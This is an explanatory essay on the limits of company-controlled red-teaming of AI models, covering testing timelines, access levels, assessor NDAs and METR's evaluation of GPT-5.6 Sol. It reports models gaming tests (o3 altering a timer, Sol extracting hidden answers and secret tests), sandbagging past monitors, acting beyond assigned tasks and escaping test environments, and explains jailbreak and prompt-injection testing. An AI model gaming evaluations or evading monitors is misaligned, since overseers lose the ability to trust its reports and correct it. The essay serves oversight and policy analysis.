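# Limits of corporate red-teaming of AI models: nondisclosure agreements, launch schedules and company-run bug bounties

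## How AI companies test their models and who controls the tests

Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers can find and fix its flaws. Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, red-team new models before release and often afterwards. A tester may try to get a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, or plant an instruction in a web page to see whether an AI agent that reads the page will follow it.

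The companies run or commission most of this testing. Outside evaluators take part mainly because the companies agree to work with them, as Axios noted in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). So the company usually decides who tests, what is in scope (the systems, flaws and methods that a test covers), how long the testers have, and what anyone may publish. Each of these decisions can change what a test finds or how much of it the public learns.

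### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" comes from military exercises in which an American "blue team" fought an enemy "red team". In cybersecurity, where the practice is mature, a red team imitates an attacker and tries to break into a particular computer system or building. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, traces the idea further back, to the devil's advocates of the Roman Catholic Church. It also distinguishes red-teaming from penetration testing, which searches a given target for exploitable holes. A red team in the older sense also examines the people and procedures around the machine.

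Until the early 2010s, most software companies were more likely to threaten hackers who found flaws than to pay them, and some hackers responded by publishing flaws on mailing lists to shame the vendor into fixing them. Google and Facebook then helped make bug bounties normal. These programmes pay people who report flaws, under rules the company sets. Coordinated disclosure became customary alongside them. Under this practice, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after allowing time for a repair. Singh and colleagues see a drawback in this arrangement, which they say turned hackers into gig workers on the companies' terms.

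Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. In 2022, Google DeepMind used one language model to write attacks on another, OpenAI had experts probe its image generator DALL-E 2, and Anthropic hired crowdworkers to write prompts that would draw out harmful answers. In most AI red-teaming, people or programs still send a model prompt after prompt until it breaks a rule. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model give an answer its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many questions.

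Some security professionals think the term "red-teaming" is now used too broadly. One told Singh and colleagues that people in the field look at tests for fairness or ethics and say "that's not really red-teaming". Another described the old job as telling a client that it needed a risk assessment, which is quite different from typing prompts. At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, participants from companies, government and universities acknowledged that the practice had no agreed best methods. People also use "red-teaming" for capability elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it red-teamed a model unless the company also says who did it, which version they tested, and for how long.

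Red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness, but not that it has none. CSET describes a red-teaming result as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions, which people then mistake for a guarantee. The result depends heavily on those conditions, which the company usually sets.

### One model from late training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and known risks. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This section uses Astra to show when most kinds of test take place, and earlier OpenAI models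 to show the rest.

During training, a company saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, and its own red team is the first to attack them. OpenAI used attacker models, including one it calls GPT-Red, to write jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity. To check whether its model Astra had learned to resist attacks in general or only familiar ones, OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Other attackers talked to the model over many turns and adjusted to its answers. In that test, Astra passed at n attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI also required alignment evaluations, which test whether the model behaves as its developers intend, before employees could use Astra. A failure could block that use. The company makes all of these decisions, and outsiders know only what it chooses to disclose.

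*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans a red-teaming campaign with invited experts. Staff decide which risks matter most, pick testers to match, choose which version of the model they will see, and write the instructions and the reporting form. For GPT-4, staff prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, and for DALL-E 3, bias and misleading images. Testers can use their own expertise to widen the scope, but staff generally make the first choice because they have seen the early results. After the campaign, staff judge whether a finding breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one.

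Red teamers found that GPT-4o sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, and OpenAI built safeguards and new automated tests in response. The testing ran in phases, and in one of them, according to OpenAI's system card for the model, 65 red teamers compared final candidates. The company also chooses what the public learns about such a campaign. Ahmad and colleagues list the scope, the versions, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples as things a developer might disclose.

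Specialist firms do some of the commissioned work. OpenAI turned to Gray Swan, which builds automated attack tools, to test Astra's resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). Across 1,810 curated attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the attacks were already known, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would handle new ones.

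External assessors have more freedom. These are outside organisations that a developer allows to test a model or review its safety evidence. Two that recur in the cases are METR and Apollo Research. METR is a nonprofit that measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can complete on its own. Apollo Research, in its review of its first year (2024), described itself as an evaluation organisation focused on deceptively aligned AI, meaning models that appear to share their developers' aims but do not. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that such groups apply their own methods to a risk area, so the assessor partly decides the scope. The company still decides whom to invite and when they receive the model.

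Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final checkpoint shortly before launch, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

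Controls on publication are even tighter. Assessors who work with OpenAI sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars them from sharing specified information without permission, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they write. METR stated at the top of its GPT-5 evaluation that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required approval of the post. No other report on METR's site was subject to this condition.

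Governments test models as well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studies and tests advanced AI, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does similar work. A guest on a Lawfare podcast counted ten such institutes or similar offices worldwide, of which only the EU AI Office is a regulator. AISI and CAISI bring their own experts and methods, but companies give them access voluntarily, and what they may say about an unreleased model depends on their agreement with the developer.

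Government testers such as AISI can find real problems. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that AISI found Astra took actions outside its assigned task in a minority of cases, including simulated supply-chain attacks, even when the testers had spelled out the limits. But AISI lacked what it needed to properly test the final configuration of the safeguards on GPT-5.5, an earlier model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complained that this left the public with only OpenAI's word. The article adds that companies have no obligation to listen to such a body.

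Companies usually run bug bounties around or after a model's release, and they set the scope, payments and duration. Testers can choose to join a public bounty, while the company decides who can join a private one. In a managed bounty, the company or a platform it hires admits testers, receives their reports, pays them and handles disclosure, so a tester who finds a flaw may have no say over when it becomes public.

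Once the model is on sale, researchers can test it without the company's invitation. They are the only testers who make all four decisions themselves, but they also have the least access, because they see only what any customer sees. The company can also close their accounts, and whether law or contract should protect them is a separate dispute.

### What each level of access lets a tester find

Testers' skill and time make little difference if the flaw cannot appear in the version they test. The table lists the main kinds of access, drawing on the trade-offs that Ahmad and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues describe.

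| Access | What a tester can learn | Limits and costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | How the finished product behaves with every filter switched on | Users already have the model; filters and usage caps hide what it can do underneath |
| Early checkpoint | Which dangerous abilities are emerging, while the company can still change course | Later training may make the finding obsolete |
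| Model without safeguards | The upper limit of harmful ability | The company must prepare and guard a version that helps with almost anything |
| Visible reasoning | Whether a model is holding back or planning to deceive | The model may leave the telling part out |
| Internal documents | What the company tested, how, and where its own results conflict | A leak could expose trade secrets and ways round the safeguards |

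When the public version of a chatbot fails to explain how to make a toxin, testers can't tell whether it is unable to or is refusing. The difference matters a great deal if somebody later finds a jailbreak, and testing a version without safeguards shows which it is. So for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of biology experts a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, and asked them how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

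Visible reasoning is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Assessors have used it to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Access to this reasoning may be becoming less useful. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that in adversarial tests it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing. An assessor who finds nothing suspicious in such a model's reasoning therefore learns less than they would have a year earlier.

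Outsiders can use a company's internal documents to check work they could not repeat. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible and estimated how much harm an attacker could do that way. Few outside groups have the equipment to run this experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others. OpenAI once gave METR much less, only an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

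Charnock and colleagues divide access to the model itself into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which give a steadier estimate of behaviour than repeated sampling. It can also let testers train the model further on their own data to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. White-box access gives a full view of the model's internal activity and can expose hidden behaviours, such as a planted backdoor, that prompting may never trigger.

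More of one kind of access does not necessarily make up for a lack of another. For example, a complete description of the training data will not reveal a backdoor that only white-box methods can detect. The time allowed also affects how useful any access is. Assessors with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, and a large set of internal documents is of little use if they have no time to read it.

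Apollo Research adds that testing a finished model, even with unlimited access, would come too late for some dangers. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, and the risk depends partly on the company's own monitoring, which evaluators can't assess from a copy of the model. Apollo cites the Hugging Face incident of 2026, which arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint. It proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. In November 2026, Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that six of its staff would spend four months working inside OpenAI.

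### Why companies keep control

The companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Criminals can use a little-known jailbreak as soon as someone publishes it, and a full transcript of a biology test may contain the instructions that the safeguards are meant to withhold. Ahmad and colleagues call these information hazards and argue for strict access rules and responsible disclosure.

Testing could also expose trade secrets. Researchers have shown that the word probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its size and design, so a tester with grey-box access could learn information valuable to competitors. Assessors who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Ahmad and colleagues also mention that testers with their own research or business interests gain a head start from seeing a model early.

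Companies also can't freely share users' conversations with outside testers, and OpenAI bases some of its safety tests on difficult cases from real use of its models. Security is another reason to limit outside access. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and restricted access to them because of how the model could be misused, and every outside account adds another way for someone to steal a model. Outside testing also takes staff time, and the company may have changed the model by the time a long test ends.

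Charnock and colleagues think that companies can handle most of these risks with tools from other industries: temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, on-site reading rooms, and interfaces that let a tester study the model while its weights stay on the company's servers. That seems right for protecting information. The risks justify cutting a recipe or a design detail out of a report, but they are a much weaker reason to keep a test short or to give a company the last word on an assessor's overall conclusion.

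If a red team finds a serious flaw a week before launch, the company has to cover the cost of a delay, explain itself in the press, and perhaps lose customers to a rival. The same company chose the testers, set the dates and will read the report first. These pressures can influence the result even if everyone acts in good faith, because narrowing the scope or cutting a few days can look like ordinary scheduling. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on what they find. Payment on those terms removes the most direct pressure, but an assessor who hopes for access to the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

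Companies also have an incentive to test their models, since a model that causes a disaster is bad for business, and CSET expects developers to keep investing in tests for the sake of their products. But Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI write that red-teaming also needs "externally specified thresholds" and some accountability for what it discovers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

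In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but writes that nobody outside them had any way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

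## Shorter testing before launch: GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In May 2024, its staff ran the company's catastrophic-risk tests on GPT-4o in one week. In April 2025, people assessing o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, told the *Financial Times* that they had only days. It is partly right to conclude from these figures that testing time collapsed, but they measure different things, and some come from OpenAI's own documents while others come from anonymous sources.

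### GPT-4: six months of tests and repairs

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launching the model, and that it had started testing some checkpoints even earlier. It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, in fields that included biological risk, nuclear risk, disinformation and law. The experts attacked early versions of the model and later versions with some safeguards, and OpenAI used their findings to retrain it.

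So the six months include the repairs. On 10 March 2023, four days before the release, OpenAI's staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version, after testing several similar versions. Comparing the six months with a later one-week evaluation means comparing a whole programme of work with one stage of another.

A person familiar with the testing told the *Financial Times* that dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. The source is unnamed, but the claim is plausible because some findings in OpenAI's own report took preparation. One red teamer connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database, a chemical catalogue and a program that plans syntheses, which allowed the model to find purchasable alternatives to a given compound. The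 demonstration used a leukaemia drug, but OpenAI noted that the same steps could produce alternatives to dangerous compounds. A tester with only a week might spend most of it building the tools.

### GPT-4o: the week before launch

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported on OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o that spring (the Sun Journal reprinted the article). OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and staff first had to run a new set of tests under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for measuring whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Staff fitted the tests into one week, despite complaints from employees, and one person told the paper, "We basically failed at the process."

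The account of pressure on the safety team comes from three people who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. The one-week testing period is better supported, because a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed it. This person called the timing "squeezed" but said that a week had been enough. The team had started dry runs a few weeks earlier and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

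Two former employees also criticised the company by name. Jan Leike, who had co-led its team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. He had left in February, so he was not describing the May tests.

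OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published that August, reports that more than 100 outside red teamers worked on the model from early March to late June. They concentrated on speech, which OpenAI held back when it released the text version in May, so the newest part of the product got far more than a week of testing. METR and Apollo Research, however, assessed the model only after the text release. METR found no significant increase in autonomous abilities over GPT-4 across 86 tasks. Apollo thought it unlikely that GPT-4o was capable of catastrophic scheming, by which it means gaming its overseers to achieve a goal. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates METR's findings to 7 August, nearly three months after the text release and too late to inform it.

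These results don't suggest that the rushed week of testing missed a catastrophic ability. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk in its own tests, and only because the model's written persuasion marginally crossed a threshold. Employees had expected the model to pass, but nobody could be sure until the tests were over. Sending out party invitations before then makes it awkward for a company to report a failing result.

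### o3: "just days", or 15 of them

On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One of them, who knew the o3 tests, said testing had been more thorough when the technology "was less important" and called the new pace "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that no law makes the companies tell the public what their models can do, "and they're all in a rush".

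Some complaints concerned the quality of the tests. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had promised specialised tests for misuse, such as training a model further on custom data to see how much it could help with a biological weapon, but had done this only with older, weaker models. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then continued to develop.

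OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. It said no standard required the extra training, and it followed best practices and documented them openly. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI released o3 five days after the newspaper's report. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that METR's work "spanned 15 days" and that METR had tested earlier checkpoints and received some of OpenAI's internal results. Consistent with that figure, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in a survey of AI companies, that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to o3 before release was more than two weeks. METR called the work a "preliminary evaluation" in its newsletter.

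Some coverage reported that testers had "less than a week." That may be true of other testers, but METR had 15 days, about eleven of them working days. The broader complaint about short testing still seems fair to me, because eleven working days is not long and o3 was more capable than METR had projected from earlier trends.

METR still found in that time that o3 tried to cheat on about 1% of all task attempts, according to OpenAI's summary. In one task, where o3 had to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer so that the code appeared implausibly fast. METR saw no sign that o3 was hiding its abilities, but warned that the model's outputs would not necessarily reveal it if it were. METR also thought that tests of a fully trained model could support only limited assurances about safety.

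### How long testers get now

METR has assessed many of OpenAI's releases, most recently GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026), so its access gives a fairer comparison over time than the six months of testing for GPT-4.

| Model | METR's access | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Only after the text release | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | An earlier checkpoint, one week before release | METR |
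| o3, April 2025 | Earlier checkpoints, over 15 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | From four weeks before release | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | METR |

METR's access grew between GPT-4o and GPT-5, reaching four weeks, which is close to the EU code's 20 business days. But this is one assessor's experience with one company. Across the industry, outside reviewers get anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days.

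The firmest evidence for 2026 concerns which version testers received. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, which addresses one of the complaints about o3. AISI could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. Transformer reported that OpenAI pointed to its own external red-teaming campaigns, which it said had confirmed that those safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. A late repair can prevent proper testing even if assessors start early, because the version that most needs checking exists only shortly before launch.

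Some testing now continues after the first release. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, and it kept testing the model during this preview. This makes it harder to give a single figure for testing time in 2026. An assessor may have a few weeks with one model and a week with the next, and there is no fixed minimum.

### Why the launch date tends to win

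A delay hurts a company immediately. The harm from an undiscovered flaw is uncertain and comes later, and much of it may fall on people with no connection to the company.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that one more day of testing has a probability *d* of exposing a flaw that would otherwise cause harm *H*. The company would bear a share *s* of that harm, and a day's delay costs it *C*. The extra day is worth it to the company only if

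*d* × *s* × *H* > *C*

For society as a whole, an extra day of testing is worthwhile if *d* × *H* > *C*, ignoring what users lose by waiting. In an invented example, the extra day has a 0.5% chance of finding the flaw, which would cause $2 billion of harm, the company would bear 10% of that harm, and the delay costs $5 million. The extra day prevents $10 million of expected harm, twice what it costs, but saves the company only $1 million, so the company launches.

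The share *s* is not always small, since a disaster can bring lawsuits and drive customers away. But it is limited in the worst cases, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, and other people would bear the rest. OpenAI's definition of a catastrophic risk included incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and City AM put the company's value at $300 billion in April 2025.

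The people who run the tests work for the leaders who set the launch date. Before the GPT-4o launch, the preparedness team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises leaders, that there would be little time to analyse them. The group could recommend a delay, but the leaders who had chosen the date would have had to agree to it. The fallback plan helped because the company would still have had something to launch if the results were bad. But the plan was useful only if the tests found the danger within the week.

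Testing also comes near the end of the schedule, so if training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, there is less time to test. The company can avoid this by starting tests on an earlier checkpoint, but that checkpoint differs slightly from the model it sells. A small adjustment to tone after testing is probably harmless, but further training could add abilities or weaken a safeguard. A sensible compromise is to run the long tests early and repeat the most important ones on the final version.

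The people who spoke to the *Financial Times* said that OpenAI was also under pressure to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. In 2023, OpenAI gave the risk of "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards" as one reason for its six months of work on GPT-4. It asked expert forecasters how to reduce that risk, and they predicted that a further six-month delay would help, but OpenAI released the model without it. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and argued for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. A rule that binds every company would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of testing longer, because no rival could use the time to get ahead.

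Companies do sometimes postpone a launch. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed Astra while it strengthened its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed security incidents involving their models, and a US senator had written to both companies to demand more information. This fits the calculation above, because the harm was no longer hypothetical and the company was already facing public criticism for it.

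### What a longer test can find

Suppose that one probe in 10,000 would expose a particular flaw, where a probe is a single prompt or attempted task. If the probes are independent and random, the chance that at least one of *n* probes finds the flaw is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Here *p* is the chance that a single probe succeeds, so (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> is the chance that all *n* probes fail. With 2,000 probes, *P* is 1 − 0.9999<sup>2,000</sup>, or about 18%. With 50,000, it is 99.3%. A team that makes 400 probes each working day would need one week to make 2,000 and 25 weeks to make 50,000.

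Users will soon make far more attempts than either team, and a million similar prompts would trigger the flaw about 100 times. Even if testers find no failures in 2,000 random probes, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in 670 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If they find none in 50,000, the limit is about one in 17,000.

But skilled testers choose their probes based on where similar models have failed, and they follow up when an answer comes close to breaking a rule. If their skill raises the chance per probe to one in 500, then 2,000 probes find the flaw 98% of the time. A good team can therefore do in a week what would take months of random testing.

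The formula can also overstate the value of a long test, because 50,000 rewordings of the same question are not 50,000 independent probes. If a flaw appears only in a language that none of the testers speak, their chance of finding it is close to zero however long they work. If there is a 30% chance that the flaw lies somewhere the team will never look, more time cannot raise the team's chance of finding it above 70%. The company would do better to bring in different testers or give the existing ones more access.

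A model's failure rate can also vary widely between tasks, so choosing the right task mattered more for o3 than adding a few days of testing. In METR's results, ten attempts would reveal cheating about 10% of the time at the overall rate of 1%, but about 90% of the time at the rate in the graphics-chip task.

The formula also doesn't account for what testers learn as they go. If it really took two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities, the testers could apply what they had learned to GPT-4o from the first day. This is a good reason for later tests of the same abilities to be shorter. Past experience doesn't help much when a model has a new ability, because someone first has to work out how to test it.

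### The case for shorter tests

OpenAI's main defence of shorter testing in 2025 was automation, and its automated tests have since become very large. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A team checking 400 tasks a day would have needed 27 weeks to review them all, work that may now be unnecessary for failures that a program can recognise.

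Some tests, however, have a minimum length. When OpenAI measured whether GPT-4o's voice could change people's political opinions, it surveyed participants again a week later to see whether the effect lasted. To test for biological threats, it randomly assigned experts and novices to work with the internet, GPT-4o, or a version trained not to refuse. Faster computers can't shorten the week's wait and do little to speed up recruiting biologists.

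Companies can also waste a long test period. In the example above, the first 30,000 probes already give a 95% chance of finding the flaw. The last 20,000 add only about four percentage points and take another ten weeks, during which users go without a better product. The dry runs for GPT-4o also show that good preparation can save time. These are fair arguments against a fixed six months for every model, and for working out how long the necessary tests will take before setting the launch date. OpenAI's leaders did the opposite with GPT-4o, setting the date first.

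Staged release is a better defence. OpenAI held back GPT-4o's voice features while outside testers kept testing them, and the GPT-5.6 preview limited how many people an undiscovered flaw could affect. After release, monitoring can catch some of the flaws that testing missed. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, even though this takes significant computing power.

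This works best for mistakes that a company can notice quickly and correct, and badly when a single failure does lasting damage, since nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once a user has them. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. For harm that a model causes inside the company before release, periodic internal assessment is more useful than extra days of testing just before launch.

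## What external assessors sign: OpenAI's contract terms and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Even with plenty of time to test a model, an assessor can tell the public only what its contract allows. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. The agreements are confidential, so an assessor could not have published these terms without OpenAI's permission.

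OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they seem to come from at least two contracts. Two excerpts use the term "Supplier" for the assessor, while the last uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party". An assessor may have signed only some of the terms.

OpenAI says it reviews assessors' writing to protect confidential information and check the facts. After such reviews, it has allowed METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular to publish reports on its models.

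### What each clause protects and what it could suppress

Under the first excerpt, an assessor may publish research based on its work only if the use is non-commercial, the text discloses no confidential information, and OpenAI has approved it in writing. This review can catch errors before publication. An assessor who has had a model for two weeks can misunderstand what it saw, and a false claim that a model can design a weapon would be hard to take back. The company may also spot a harmless-looking detail that would reveal to a competitor how the model works.

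But the excerpt doesn't list the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval, and it sets no deadline for a decision. OpenAI could reject an accurate report that contains no secrets, or approve it months after the launch, and still be within its rights. This power is much broader than its stated purpose requires, because a company can protect its secrets by removing them from a report and only needs to see a draft to point out mistakes.

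The second excerpt defines confidential information as including not only OpenAI's finances, customers and technology but also the "Supplier Work Product", which is what the assessor creates or discovers. OpenAI has good reason to keep dangerous transcripts secret, but the clause also covers the assessor's own notes, scores and conclusions. The assessor must ask permission to release them, and OpenAI can refuse without giving a reason. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much control by a developer over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence. In some agreements OpenAI may even own the work, since the first excerpt mentions rights that the company "licenses back" to the assessor.

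Anything an assessor learns from a version of a model is also confidential if OpenAI hasn't released that version by the date the assessor proposes to publish. So before launch, an assessor can't warn the public about a model without OpenAI's agreement. After launch, results from the released version no longer fall under this definition, but results from earlier checkpoints still do.

An assessor might find that an early checkpoint will help plan a cyberattack, and OpenAI might then train the behaviour away before releasing the model. There is a case for keeping the finding secret, because nobody outside the company will ever use that checkpoint, and a detailed account of the flaw might help an attacker find what remains of it in the released version. But the public then never learns how serious the problem was, or whether the repair removed it or only hid it. The same restriction covers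 versions without safeguards, which OpenAI doesn't sell, so some of the assessors' most useful results are the hardest to publish.

The agreement's terms are also confidential. This may protect prices and security arrangements, and it keeps one assessor from using another's contract to bargain. It could also stop an assessor from telling readers what kinds of information it agreed to withhold. Readers who don't know that a company had to approve a report will trust it too much. OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing the excerpts, though it also asks for NDAs elsewhere, such as in its private bounty for biological safeguards.

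In the last excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses a piece of information, except that trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain secret. Neither of the "Supplier" excerpts contains this limit. Two years is a long time for an AI model, though it is short by the standards of many industries and protects a company's plans while competitors could still use them. If OpenAI had told an assessor something about GPT-4o when it released the model in May 2024, the assessor could not have published it until May 2026, a month before METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol.

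The trade-secret exception could matter more than the two-year limit. Broadly, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Some evidence about risk fits that description. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that trade secrets and evidence about risk overlap, and that the overlap leads to arguments and redactions (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

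In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months. To do this, it needed to know how long OpenAI had already had similar models in-house, and it assumed 60 days. OpenAI then gave it confidential information that allowed a firmer judgement. Readers learn only that METR considers its final upper limit justified. Both competitors and people trying to judge the danger would want to know how far ahead OpenAI is internally.

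The last excerpt also allows disclosures required by law or a court order, as long as the assessor tries to limit them and lets the other party take part in the proceedings. The published text contains no exception that lets an assessor voluntarily warn a regulator, or another developer whose model may have the same flaw, though the full agreements may contain one.

OpenAI's rule that pay never depends on results covers both money and credits for using its models. METR refuses payment from AI companies, although it says it uses "significant free tokens" from them, meaning free use of their models. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. These policies are stricter than OpenAI's rule, but they don't give METR any more say over access or publication. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent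 Verification Organizations* that the developer controls the terms whether it pays the evaluators or just invites them.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to running it in OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks inside the company. The public could see considerably less. METR's main measurement still failed because the model cheated so often.

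The measurement is called a time horizon. METR takes software tasks for which it knows roughly how long a skilled person needs, has the model attempt each one, and fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *P* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *b* sets how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

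METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. It then calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

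| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

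The results differ so much because the estimate is sensitive to performance on the longest tasks. In an invented example with *b* = 1, a model honestly completes 40% of its 16-hour tasks, which gives a horizon of about 11 hours. If it completes another 50% by cheating and the testers count those as successes, its success rate rises to 90% and its horizon to 144 hours.

None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The choice made little difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier. Its estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes with cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50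 minutes with cheating counted as success.

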